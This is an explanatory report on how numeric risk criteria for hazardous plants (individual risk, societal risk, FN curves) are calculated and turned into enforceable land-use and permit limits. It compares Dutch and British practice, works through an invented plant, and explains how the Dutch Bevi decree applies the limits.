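# How numeric risk criteria for hazardous plants become enforceable site and land-use limits

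## What do individual risk, societal risk and the FN curve measure?

Chemical plants, fuel depots and gas stores hold substances that can kill people beyond the site fence when a tank bursts or a hose tears. Governments manage this danger by making operators run their sites safely and by controlling where a new plant may go, how much it may store and what anyone may build around it. The question often arises in a planning application, such as when a developer wants to build homes a few hundred metres from an ammonia tank and the planning authority must decide whether to allow them.

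Keeping every home out of reach of the worst conceivable accident would take a great deal of land out of use. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) describes such separation as often very expensive. Because people already live with other involuntary risks, such as traffic, authorities accept a certain minor risk from hazardous plants too, and so they need to know how large the risk is at a given place.

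Individual risk and societal risk are the two main measures used in numeric risk criteria. Individual risk is the yearly probability that one person at a stated place, or in a stated situation, suffers a stated harm from the hazard. Societal risk, which Dutch law calls group risk, is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people they kill or harm at once. A planner can use individual risk to judge whether a particular place is safe to live in, and societal risk to judge how badly accidents could affect a whole town and how often.

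### From a tank to a figure

Analysts calculate individual risk and societal risk with a quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which combines accident frequencies, physical effects and exposed people. *Wat is een QRA?* (2009), an introduction for officials published by the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), describes the steps Dutch analysts follow.

The analyst first chooses which installations to include, leaving out any vessel whose release could not kill anyone beyond the site boundary. If a site has fewer than five installations, the analyst includes them all. At every site, the analyst also includes loading points, storage sheds and vessels where a runaway reaction could start, because analysts had sometimes left these out even though in many cases they determined the total risk.

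For each installation, the analyst then lists the accidents that could release the substance, whatever their cause. These are called losses of containment. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) lists three for a storage tank: the whole content escapes at once, the whole content flows out in ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10 mm hole. The Dutch calculation includes an accident only if its frequency is at least 10^-9 a year and it could kill 1% of the people exposed somewhere outside the fence.

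Analysts assign each accident a frequency. In the Dutch method this is a standard figure for the type of equipment, which assumes that the company has a working safety management system. If the system does not work, RIVM tells analysts not to raise the frequency; the company has to repair the system instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also has a set of established failure rates for planning cases. If the set does not include a suitable rate, the inspector estimates one after consulting specialists. Norway allows more use of local evidence. Lager (2026), in *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances*, written for the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection, prefers a company's own leak data to the generic models if the data are specific, well documented and more relevant.

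The analyst splits a leak into branches for the different ways it could develop. Flammable gas may ignite at once and burn as a jet or fireball, drift and ignite later, or disperse harmlessly. An automatic valve may shut off the flow or fail to. Multiplying the leak's frequency by the probabilities of the branches leading to an outcome gives that outcome's frequency. Software then calculates how fast the substance escapes, how a pool evaporates, how a cloud spreads, and how much heat or blast reaches each distance.

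Effect distances depend heavily on the weather, so Dutch analysts usually describe them for both an average day with wind at 5 metres a second and a very stable night with wind at 1.5 metres a second. On such a night, a toxic cloud dilutes slowly and stays lethal for longer.

The analyst then converts each dose into a chance of death. For toxic gases, the analyst uses a probit relation, a dose-effect curve that gives the fraction of people killed at a given concentration and exposure time. Heat radiation has a similar curve. For explosions, the chance of death depends on peak pressure and is higher indoors because buildings can collapse. The analyst now has a frequency and a chance of death for every accident and every place on the map, and only has to add up the results.

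### The sums

An invented plant with only two possible accidents can show how the addition works. Point X is outside the plant's fence, where someone might want to build.

| | Accident A | Accident B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |
| Chance of killing a person at X, if the accident happens | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People killed in all | 12 | 150 |

A frequency of 10^-5 a year means an average of one accident in 100,000 years at a single plant, or one a year among 100,000 identical plants. The accident could still happen tomorrow. The chance at X accounts for everything that has to go wrong for someone standing there to be harmed, including the wind blowing toward them.

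Individual risk at a place x adds up, over all accidents i, the frequency f of each accident times its chance p of killing a person at x:

IR(x) = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ(x)

For X this gives 10^-5 × 0.2 + 10^-6 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10^-6 a year, four fifths of it from accident A. An analyst can repeat the sum across a grid of points and join places with equal values to draw a risk contour on the map. Planners look mainly at the contour for 10^-6, or one in a million a year.

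For societal risk the sum runs over accidents by size. F(N) is the yearly frequency of all accidents that kill N or more people:

F(N) = Σ fᵢ, over every accident with Nᵢ ≥ N

Both accidents kill at least 10 people, so F(10) = 10^-5 + 10^-6 = 1.1 × 10^-5 a year. Only accident B kills 100 or more, so F(100) = 10^-6 a year. Plotting F against N gives the FN curve. For the invented plant, the curve is a staircase that stays at 1.1 × 10^-5 up to 12 deaths, drops to 10^-6 up to 150 deaths, and is zero beyond that. A real plant's curve has many more steps, and analysts draw both axes on logarithmic scales because the values span several powers of ten.

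A point on the FN curve at N = 100 gives the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths, not exactly 100. The curve can only stay level or fall as N grows, because every accident counted at a higher N is also counted at every lower N.

Potential loss of life (PLL) is the expected number of deaths a year:

PLL = Σ fᵢ × Nᵢ

In this example, PLL is 10^-5 × 12 + 10^-6 × 150 = 2.7 × 10^-4 deaths a year, or one death in about 3,700 years. PLL is also the area under the FN curve when both axes are linear. The curve's height is 1.1 × 10^-5 for the first 12 deaths and 10^-6 for the next 138, which gives the same total. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency describes calculating PLL by multiplying the individual risk at each location by the number of people there, allowing for the shelter of buildings, and summing over the whole area that an accident could reach.

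PLL is convenient because it is a single figure, but it does not show the shape of the FN curve. In the example, accident B contributes slightly more to PLL than accident A (1.5 × 10^-4 against 1.2 × 10^-4), though it is ten times rarer. A plant whose only possible accident killed one person every 3,700 years on average would have the same PLL as this one but no risk of a disaster. Anyone who thinks 150 deaths in one night are worse for a community than 150 deaths spread over centuries needs the FN curve to distinguish the two.

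The *Kwantitatieve risicoanalyse (QRA)* of the Hoogvliet distribution centre, an annex to a Dutch zoning plan, concludes that the 10^-6 contour stays inside the site boundary and that societal risk does not exceed the orientation value, the FN line Dutch authorities compare it against.

### Why planners need both

Suppose the developer gets permission for a large estate near the invented plant, and that with the estate full each accident would kill 100 more people. The individual risk at X is still 2.5 × 10^-6, because the tank fails as often as before and the cloud is as poisonous. But accident A now kills 112 people and accident B kills 250. F(100) rises elevenfold, from 10^-6 to 1.1 × 10^-5 a year, and PLL rises about fivefold, to 1.37 × 10^-3. F(10) stays the same because both accidents already killed more than ten people, so an authority that checked the curve only at N = 10 would see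 no increase in risk.

Convention is part of the reason that individual risk does not change when new homes are built. Homes bring traffic and other ignition sources, which will ignite a drifting gas cloud that reaches them. The Dutch rules keep this effect out of the individual-risk contour. RIVM has analysts assume that any flammable cloud crossing the boundary ignites at its largest extent, and only the group-risk calculation uses the actual ignition sources. Lager makes the same assumption for Norway, on the grounds that a planning zone should not depend on traffic density, housing density or how many people use the area for recreation. Otherwise, each new street could move the contour that limits later building.

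An accident can also kill people well outside the contour. RIVM illustrates this with an ammonia storage tank whose contours for 10^-6, 10^-7 and 10^-8 lie at 75, 150 and 300 metres. If the whole tank empties on a still night with a north-easterly wind, the cloud can kill people more than 2 kilometres to the south-west. In a more common and less unfavourable type of weather, the deadly distance is 900 metres. The risk at 2 kilometres is still minute, because the tank would have to fail completely in that weather with the wind from that direction. This makes the danger negligible for a single household, but at a hospital or stadium in the same place, the same rare accident could kill many people at once.

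Individual risk gives planners little guidance between the contour and the outer limit of lethal effects. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency points out that most of the societal risk arises in that band, because few people live inside the safety distance and the death toll of a large accident therefore depends mainly on how densely people live beyond it. In an empty field beside the plant's fence, individual risk may be high, but societal risk is zero because nobody is there.

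Societal risk depends on how many people are exposed, so analysts need rules for whom to count. Dutch analysts count the people in the influence area, which usually extends to the distance at which an accident could kill 1% of those present. They map the population in detail inside the 10^-8 contour and use standard densities further out. They allow for the hours that people spend at home, at school or in the office. They exclude workers and visitors on the site and everyone travelling past, including drivers stuck in traffic, so even a busy motorway beside a plant adds nothing to the calculated societal risk.

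The Dutch external-safety decree, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), also excludes small accidents from group risk, which it defines as the cumulative yearly chances that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die. An accident that kills nine people does not count toward group risk, though it does raise the individual risk of each of the nine. The decree is no longer in force, but the current rule, quoted by RIVM (2026), keeps the threshold of ten and has municipalities take into account the chance that a group of ten or more people dies.

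### One in a million of what?

Individual risk needs two further choices before it means anything: which harm, and to whom. The Netherlands and Britain choose differently.

The Dutch form of individual risk is location-based risk (*plaatsgebonden risico*). The decree in the Staatsblad defines it as the yearly chance that a person who stayed continuously and unprotected at a place outside the site would die as a direct result of an accident at the site involving a dangerous substance. Municipal documents, such as one in the Gemeenteblad (2026), still use nearly the same wording. Real people move around, shelter indoors and flee, but accounting for this would require assumptions about a particular person's movements, which have no bearing on whether a plot of land is suitable for housing. Lager defends the Norwegian version, which also assumes that the person stays put and seeks no shelter,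 by arguing similarly that an assessment should not rest on assumptions that can easily change or that are beyond anyone's control. According to the guidelines, this makes the result somewhat conservative.

HSE's planning advice instead uses the risk of receiving a dangerous dose, which HSE defines as one that would cause severe distress to everyone exposed, leave a substantial number needing medical attention and some needing hospital treatment, and kill about 1%. The risk is calculated for "a typical house resident", generally allowing for the shelter buildings provide and the likelihood that people are outdoors at the time. HSE draws three contours, at 10, 1 and 0.3 chances per million per year (cpm) of receiving a dangerous dose or worse. One cpm is 10^-6 a year, the same number as the Dutch line for homes.

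The two lines do not mean the same thing, and the invented plant shows by how much they can differ. Suppose that the cloud from accident A reaches X in 40% of cases and kills half the people outdoors there, which makes up the 0.2 in the table. Suppose that accident B reaches X in half of all cases and kills everyone outdoors, which makes up the 0.5. Suppose also that whatever reaches X delivers at least a dangerous dose in the open. Then:

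- The Dutch measure gives 2.5 × 10^-6, as before.
- Counting dangerous doses to a person always outdoors gives 10^-5 × 0.4 + 10^-6 × 0.5, which is 4.5 cpm. It is higher because a survivor of the cloud counts as much as a victim.
- Now let the person be a resident who spends a tenth of the time outdoors, in a house that keeps out enough of A's gas but is no help against B. The figure falls to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 cpm.

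With the same tank and the same location, X lies inside a one-in-a-million line under two of these definitions and outside it under the other. The harm measure moves the British contour outwards, and the allowance for shelter moves it back in. The size of each shift depends on the substance, the weather and the building, so no fixed factor converts one country's contour into the other's. People sometimes compare national limits by their exponents alone, which can make the stricter country look more lenient.

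The inputs differ as well. HSE assumes that the site holds the full quantity allowed by its hazardous substances consent, the planning permission to keep stated amounts of dangerous substances, because the operator could bring in that amount at any time. An operator who keeps a tank half empty therefore gets the same contour, and would have to give up part of the consent to get a smaller one.

### What the number still lacks

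The individual risk at X is two and a half times the Dutch value for homes, but this calculation alone does not oblige anyone to act.

The parties first have to agree on the risk figure. If the developer's consultant gets 0.9 and the operator's consultant gets 2.5 because they use different software, a legal limit of 1 can lead to a dispute over models. The Dutch government addressed this problem through regulations that have prescribed one program, SAFETI-NL, and a manual since January 2008. The Provinciaal blad's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023) also makes the method part of the definition. It defines calculated group risk as the group risk that one of three named software packages yields under the official calculation rules.

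The limit must also specify who has to apply it and when. The decree in the Staatsblad applies to the competent authority, the public body that decides on permits and zoning plans, when it makes those decisions. It does not require a family to move out of a house at X. The text must also set out what happens when the risk is too high. The authority must observe 10^-6 for homes, schools and hospitals, but must only take it into account for smaller offices, shops and restaurants. Although the number and the calculation are the same, an authority with good reasons may allow a restaurant where the risk exceeds 10^-6, but not a school.

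In Britain, HSE has risk contours, a method and a statutory right to be consulted, but it describes its role as advisory, with no power to refuse an application. In Norway, the contours themselves have so far lacked a firm legal basis. The civil protection directorate published criteria for acceptable risk around hazardous sites in 2013 and wants planning zones around all of the country's roughly 200 major-accident establishments. As of August 2026, however, the regulations did not explicitly require those establishments to calculate a risk contour, according to Lager. That requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

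## Where did one in a million and the other limits come from?

The Netherlands and Britain both use a risk of one in a million a year, but they reached it by different reasoning and use it for different purposes. In the Netherlands, it is the highest location-based risk at which authorities may allow new homes. In Britain's general framework for industrial risk, it is the level below which HSE would not usually ask an operator to do more, and the maximum risk allowed for the public is a hundred times higher.

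### The Dutch numbers

Ale (2023), in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*, writes that the Dutch authorities regulated hazardous industry from the early nineteenth century more out of worry about major accidents than about the safety of workers. In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the worry was about liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which can escape as a drifting cloud or burn as a fireball. The government had to decide where ships could land LPG and how close to homes it could be stored, so it needed to decide what level of risk it would accept. It set out a general approach in *Premises for Risk Management*, a policy paper attached to the first National Environmental Policy Plan in the late 1980s.

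The usual account of 10^-6 starts with children aged about 10 to 14, the age group least likely to die. Their yearly death rate was roughly 10^-4, or one in 10,000. The policy allowed a hazardous plant to add at most 1% to that rate, which gives 10^-6. Choosing the safest age group was cautious, because the same extra risk is a smaller share of the death rate at any other age. In the early 1990s, a British man of 60 had about a 1 in 65 chance of dying within a year, so one in a million would have added less than a hundredth of 1% to his risk.

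The government allowed more time where plants and homes already stood close together. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, an interim value of 10^-5 applied to plants that already had a permit, and it had to fall to 10^-6 by 2010.

For societal risk the Dutch drew a line on the FN graph:

F = 10^-3 / N²

The Dutch line passes through 10 deaths at 10^-5 a year, 100 deaths at 10^-7 and 1,000 deaths at 10^-9. It allows accidents with 100 deaths to happen only a hundredth as often as accidents with 10, whereas a government that cared only about the expected number of deaths would allow them a tenth as often. This extra strictness toward large accidents is called risk aversion. On logarithmic axes, the Dutch line has a slope of -2, while a line with no risk aversion has a slope of -1.

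### Flixborough, Canvey Island and the nuclear inquiries

In June 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, and killed 28 people. The government appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Its reports recommended new legislation (IChemE, *Nomenclature for hazard and risk assessment*). HSE did not yet have numeric criteria for planning. Its advice in the 1970s and early 1980s rested mainly on professional judgement, helped by calculations of how far hypothetical releases would spread and sometimes by estimates of their likelihood (Nussey, 1992).

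HSE carried out its first large test of calculated risk at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where two companies had permission to build oil refineries. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the study arose from a public inquiry into whether to revoke one of the permissions. HSE examined the whole group of installations. It estimated the chance of a major accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties, after safety improvements, at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

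The individual-risk limits came out of a different dispute, over the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could discuss them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

To set a limit for workers, HSE looked for the highest risk that substantial groups ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofworkers faced a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE took 1 in 1,000 as the most that a large group should bear for much of a working life. It reasoned that the maximum for a member of the public had to be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000. It cited the average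 risk of dying in a traffic accident, which "as it happens" was the same, as support for this limit and not as its source.

At the other end, HSE asked what risk people live with without changing their behaviour. It settled on one in a million a year, about the chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), usually called R2P2, kept these values and applied them to work activities generally. It has three bands for the yearly risk of death:

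- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between those values and one in a million, provided that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.
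- **Broadly acceptable:** below one in a million. HSE would not usually press for more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

HSE had also published criteria for building near hazardous sites in 1989. It based them on the nuclear document, about ten years of its own casework and the views of the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which had quoted a Royal Society study group. HSE's three contour values come from these criteria: 10 cpm was the upper bound, 1 cpm the lower bound, and about 0.3 cpm applied to developments with many highly susceptible people. By using a dangerous dose, HSE avoided having to predict exactly who would die, but it acknowledged that this made the values harder to compare with other risks of death.

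These criteria were based partly on the number of people exposed. HSE treated the risk as substantial if 25 or more people would live where the risk exceeded the upper bound, because a group of that size would probably include someone highly susceptible. Each shopper in a supermarket runs very little risk because they are there only briefly, but an accident would strike a full building. HSE therefore treated 100 people in a shop at peak times as equivalent to 10 houses.

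### One point for large accidents

R2P2 gives only one numeric criterion for societal risk. HSE proposes to regard the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE had in mind cases where society has some choice, such as a chemical site that continues to operate beside a housing estate.

HSE based the point on Canvey Island, but the number of deaths changed in the process. The nuclear document had compared the 1 in 5,000 figure for Canvey with the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of overtopping below 1 in 1,000 a year, and inferred that society would tolerate a major event at 1 in 1,000 at most and would want 1 in 5,000 where possible. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances then used Canvey to judge the transport of dangerous goods. It set the limit for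 a local community at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 and drew a line of slope -1 through that point.

R2P2 uses the same frequency, once in 5,000 years, but for accidents with 50 or more deaths. The committee's line, with a slope of -1, would permit such accidents once in 500 years, so the 2001 criterion is ten times stricter. HSE wrote that the committee had endorsed the Canvey limit, but in explaining the criterion it did not mention the earlier figure or give a reason for the change.

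The committee also applied the line from the Canvey judgement to other ports and to road and rail routes, so that no community beside them would face a higher societal risk than Canvey's. To set a national level for closer scrutiny, it divided the Canvey risk by the tonnage handled there and multiplied the result by the tonnage for the whole country. It could not decide whether a risk above that level would be intolerable. HSE justified this "reading across" on the grounds that the hazards were similar and the Canvey work had received a lot of public scrutiny. It warned in 2001 that the criteria might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

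### The two lines side by side

The R2P2 point can be extended into a line by assuming a slope of -1. Fifty deaths times 1 in 5,000 is 10^-2, so the line is F = 10^-2/N. The table compares this line with the Dutch line and with the invented plant from the previous section, as it was before the new estate.

| Deaths, N or more | Dutch line (per year) | British line (per year) | British line divided by Dutch | Invented plant (per year) |
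|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 50 | 4 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-4 | 500 | 10^-6 |
| 100 | 10^-7 | 10^-4 | 1,000 | 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 10^-5 | 10,000 | 0 |

At 100 deaths the plant is ten times above the Dutch line and a hundred times below the British one.

Only the British value at 50 deaths is HSE's published criterion. The others depend on the slope of the FN curve. HSE had declared no formal policy on FN curves beyond the point in R2P2, according to a note by UKOPA (2007), the association of British pipeline operators. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of -1 for inspectors' use.

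The British and Dutch lines serve different purposes, so the table does not show that Britain accepts a thousand times as much danger. The British line marks the most risk HSE would tolerate, and an operator below it still has to reduce the risk until it is ALARP. The Dutch line is a level against which an authority has to justify its decision, and the authority may approve a risk above it. A closer British counterpart might be the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which the withdrawn guidance placed at about 10^-4/N, a hundredth of the British line. That boundary equals the Dutch line at 10 deaths and is ten times higher at 100.

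The limits also apply to different decisions. HSE wrote the R2P2 criterion for existing sites and used its dangerous-dose contours for new building, reasoning that refusing new homes costs much less than altering existing homes or plants. In 2008, *Recommendations on land use*, by the board that investigated the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, described a method for using societal risk in British planning as still to be devised. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared Britain and the Netherlands and found that the resulting land use and levels of risk were very similar, despite the countries' different legal and historical settings.

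The difference in slope is real, however, if we accept HSE's assumption. The gap between the lines widens tenfold with every tenfold increase in deaths, because the Dutch limit is stricter for larger accidents purely on account of their size.

### Objections and replies

The limit depends largely on the baseline chosen. If the Dutch had applied their 1% rule to the annual risk of death averaged over a whole lifetime, which HSE put at about 1 in 100, the limit would have been 10^-4 a year. That is HSE's ceiling for the public and a hundred times the actual Dutch limit. Death statistics don't determine which age group to use as the baseline, or whether a plant may add 0.1%, 1% or 10% to it.

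Michael Barnes QC, who led the inquiry into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point, challenged the British levels and proposed 1 in 100,000 for members of the public and an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers. In 1992 HSE adopted his public figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because such stations could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large industrial plants in general. It rejected his average for workers as a regulatory standard because a company could change the average by counting more people, such as contractors or staff who never handled radiation.

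HSE's broader defence was that the numbers were guidelines to interpret with common sense. It conceded in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often settles the matter first. This defence is reasonable for a framework that leaves room for judgement, but it gives less support to a fixed contour that decides whether someone may build a house, because a small difference in the calculated risk can change the outcome.

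Another complaint is that a risk number leaves out what people get in return and whether they agreed to the risk. HSE accepted that a fixed limit alone could sacrifice large benefits to protect people against unrealistic worst cases. It also thought that weighing costs against benefits was not enough, because that sets no upper bound on the risk one person may have to bear. Its three bands combine the two approaches. Benefits normally cannot justify a risk in the top band, but they count in the middle one. In planning advice, HSE assumed that each project brought an average benefit and offered to discuss cases where the local authority felt strongly either way. Dutch authorities weigh societal risk against the benefits of the activity, as Uijt de Haag and colleagues explain, but the 10^-6 limit for homes applies regardless of benefits.

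Consent is harder to reflect in a numeric limit. HSE held that experts alone should not make the final judgements about tolerable risk, which belonged to the people who bear it, through public discussion and representative institutions. At Canvey, this meant that Parliament debated and ministers decided, which is not the same as the residents agreeing. The public may also want stricter controls than the risk figures alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low. The public consultation had supported licensing, and HSE used the case to show that societal concerns can outweigh both individual risk and cost-benefit analysis.

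The slope of an FN line is a value judgement too. Supporters of the Dutch slope can argue that a disaster overwhelms hospitals and leaves whole streets bereaved, while supporters of -1 can answer that a steeper line means spending more to prevent a death in a rare disaster than a death in a common accident. The transport committee made no adjustment for aversion to large accidents. HSE later told inspectors to prefer potential loss of life as their measure, because research had questioned using an explicit mathematical aversion to scale.

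The choice can change which safety measure an operator buys first. At the invented plant, accident B contributes 1.25 times as much as accident A to potential loss of life. Multiplying each frequency by the square of the number of deaths, in keeping with the Dutch slope, makes B count about 16 times as much. An operator who could afford to halve the frequency of only one accident would have a slight reason to choose B under the first calculation and a much stronger one under the second.

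## How did the Dutch decree turn a contour into refusals, distances and permit conditions?

For about twenty years the Dutch risk values were only policy. Courts took them as a starting point when reviewing a permit or a plan, but the values' legal force remained unsettled. One result was that an authority licensing a new LPG filling station had to keep it a set distance from homes, but a municipality planning new homes beside an existing station did not have to keep the same distance.

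The environment minister announced binding rules in 1993. According to the explanatory memorandum printed with the decree in the Staatsblad, the government then spent years deciding which level of administration should set the values, when others might depart from them and how strongly they should control planning. The work sped up after the fireworks disaster in Enschede in 2000, and the decree followed in May 2004. Its Dutch name is usually shortened to Bevi.

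### Whom the values bind

The Bevi's values are environmental quality requirements, a type of Dutch legal norm that specifies the condition some part of the environment must be in by a certain date. These norms bind public bodies, not the company that runs a plant or the people who live beside it. This suits the problem because the risk to residents depends on both what the plant does and who may build nearby, and neither the company nor a developer controls both. A public body can have the company reduce the danger at the plant, keep people at a distance, or do both.

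Articles 4 and 5 list the decisions in which public bodies must apply the values. Article 4 covers the environmental permits that the municipal or provincial executive grants for new plants and for changes that increase an existing plant's location-based risk. Article 5 covers zoning plans, changes to them and exemptions from them. The values therefore prevent plants and homes from being built too close together, whichever comes first.

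Articles 6, 7 and 8 set the same figure, 10^-6 a year, for new plants, changed plants and new construction. How legally binding the figure is depends on the building.

- **Vulnerable buildings** have a limit value, and the authority may not allow a higher risk.
- **Less vulnerable buildings** have a target value. The authority must meet it as far as possible and may depart from it only for weighty reasons, which it has to state in the decision.

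The government did not define "weighty reasons", because it held that departing from a target value was mainly the local authority's responsibility. It suggested that an authority might have such reasons for a sports field, for filling a small gap in a built-up area or for replacing an existing building. It considered a hard upper limit for less vulnerable buildings but rejected it, fearing that authorities would come to see any risk below it as safe enough. As a result, no calculated risk, however high, automatically rules out a new building in this category, such as a restaurant.

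Dutch environmental law normally protects an existing quality that is better than the norm. Under Article 9 of the Bevi, this rule does not apply where the risk is already well below 10^-6, because otherwise a company whose plant caused a risk of 10^-8 at the nearest home could never expand in a way that raised it. Companies and developers may therefore increase the risk up to the limit.

### Which buildings count

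Article 1 sorts buildings and sites into the two classes.

| Vulnerable: limit value | Less vulnerable: target value |
|---|---|
| Homes in general | Scattered homes, at most two per hectare, and homes that go with a job or business |
| Hospitals, care homes, schools and children's day care | Sports halls, swimming pools and playgrounds |
| Offices and hotels above 1,500 m² | Smaller offices and hotels, and most restaurants |
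| Shops above 2,000 m², or complexes of more than five shops above 1,000 m² in total, if they include a supermarket or department store | Other shops |
| Campsites and holiday sites for more than 50 people staying several days | Smaller campsites and sports grounds |
| | Most industrial buildings, and installations such as telephone exchanges and power stations if an accident could damage them |

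The government based the division on society's views on who deserves special protection. It gave priority to people who are present day and night, and to children, the elderly and the sick. It also considered how many people use a building, how long they stay and how easily they can escape. The 1,500 m² threshold represents an office with more than 50 people. If a building has several uses, the most vulnerable use determines its category, so a block with small offices and flats counts as vulnerable.

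These criteria can conflict. A family in an isolated farmhouse runs the same individual risk as a family in a terraced house at the same distance from the plant. Both homes are occupied day and night, which would put them in the stricter class, but the farmhouse is in the weaker one because it has few neighbours. The building classes therefore make the strictness of the value depend on the number of people present, although that number is not used to calculate individual risk.

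The Bevi sets no individual-risk value for some people. When authorities apply the individual-risk values, they do not treat a hazardous company's own offices and canteen as vulnerable or less vulnerable buildings, nor those of a neighbouring company that also falls under the decree. Road users have no value because they usually pass through quickly. Near a site covered by the European major-accident rules, the authority must consider the consequences for users of main roads and railways, but it does not have to compare them with a number.

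### Three decisions about X

At point X, outside the invented plant from the first section, the location-based risk is 2.5 × 10^-6 a year. The consequences for homes there depend on which decision comes first.

Suppose the plant already exists and a developer asks the municipality to rezone X for housing. The municipality must refuse, because the risk there exceeds the limit value. It must also refuse an office of 1,600 m², but it may allow one of 1,400 m² if it can give weighty reasons.

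Now suppose that the zoning plan already allows homes at X, though nobody has built any, and the company applies for a permit to build the plant. The Bevi also protects "projected" buildings, those the current plan allows, so the permit authority must refuse the plant as designed.

In the third case, the plant exists, an old zoning plan allows homes at X, and a builder applies for a building permit. When the decree appeared, the authority could not cite the risk as a reason to refuse the permit. Articles 4 and 5 did not cover the decision, and the authority had to grant the application if it met the requirements of the Housing Act.

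This gap was large. The memorandum in the Staatsblad cites a survey in which 85% of the municipalities examined had about half of their zoning plans out of date. Earlier research had found that the problem could in principle arise on an average of 60% of the land in the larger cities. The minister announced legislation that would require building applications to be tested directly against the risk values. Until then, the Bevi only stopped provinces from exempting municipalities from the duty to revise plans that breached the limit value, and its clean-up rules covered homes built under old plans.

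### Calculation or table

An authority needs to know where the 10^-6 contour runs before it can refuse anything. The Bevi provides two ways to locate it, depending on the type of site.

For complex sites, article 15 requires a site-specific QRA under rules set by the minister. These include plants under the European major-accident rules, designated railway yards and sites that store dangerous goods in connection with transport. Some common installations also need a calculation once they exceed a threshold:

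- LPG filling stations with a throughput of 1,500 m³ a year or more
- cooling systems with 10,000 kg of ammonia or more
- stores for packaged chemicals with a floor area above 2,500 m², or where workers load or unload very toxic substances outdoors more than a hundred times a year.

For smaller installations of these common types, the authority looks up a distance in a ministerial regulation, based on the substances and safety measures. This distance replaces the limit value or target value, so an authority that keeps homes beyond it complies without doing any calculations. The government expected this standard approach to cover more than 90% of the sites subject to the decree.

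The tables save money as well as time. The largest sites already have a QRA in the safety report that the operator must submit. At other complex sites, the permit authority can demand risk figures only when the operator applies for a permit. A municipality that wants to plan homes near a site with no available study has to commission one itself. An authority is not allowed to use an operator's figures if they were last updated more than five years ago.

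A fixed distance can be longer than a calculation for a particular installation would give. The Bevi therefore lets the minister designate categories of installation for which the authority may use a calculation if it judges that a shorter distance is enough, given the substances the site may hold and the measures in place. Outside those categories, the distance in the table applies, and neither the operator nor the developer can use a more favourable study to shorten it.

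Both routes treat each site separately. If two plants each expose a home to a risk of 0.8 × 10^-6, both pass, although the home's total risk is 1.6 × 10^-6. The government thought adding the risks up was technically possible but would require too much work from companies and authorities. It relied on experience that combined risks stayed below the limits for existing situations, which started at 10^-5. An authority may still consider the combined risk when it weighs the interests in a case. The calculation rules also cover domino effects, in which an accident at one site sets off another at a neighbouring site.

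### How a valve becomes a condition

Suppose that the company can fit an automatic shut-off valve that reduces the frequency of accident A from 10^-5 to 2 × 10^-6 a year. Accident B stays at 10^-6, and the chances of death at X do not change. The risk at X becomes:

2 × 10^-6 × 0.2 + 10^-6 × 0.5 = 0.9 × 10^-6 a year

X now lies outside the 10^-6 contour, so the limit value no longer prevents the municipality from allowing homes. The margin is small because accident B alone accounts for half of the permitted risk. The municipality can allow the homes only while accident A happens no more than 2.5 × 10^-6 times a year on average. Without the valve, accident A would happen four times as often as that.

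The future residents therefore depend on a valve that belongs to the company. A calculation that assumes the valve does not oblige the company to install or maintain it, so the permit must require a working valve. The company would then breach its permit by removing the valve, even if nobody recalculated the contour. It never has to show that the risk at X is below 10^-6, since that duty belongs to the authority.

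Under Article 8(3), a municipality may approve homes before a planned measure, such as the valve, is in place if binding rules ensure that the risk will meet the limit value within three years. During those years, the limit is 10^-5. X qualifies because its present risk of 2.5 × 10^-6 is below that temporary limit. The government explained in the Staatsblad that the permit, the zoning plan or a preparatory planning decision must contain a rule aimed at the measure, and that the authority must enforce it. The permit authority can update or amend the existing permit on its own initiative, without waiting for the company to apply.

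Quantities are treated the same way as equipment. When authorities draw a safety contour under article 14, they assess the risk on the basis of the permits in force. If they allow a calculation in place of a table distance, they consider the substances the site is permitted to hold. As in HSE's planning advice, they use the permitted quantity rather than the operator's current practice. The permit therefore has to cap any delivery numbers or stock levels assumed in the calculation, because otherwise the operator could lawfully exceed the figures used for the planning decision.

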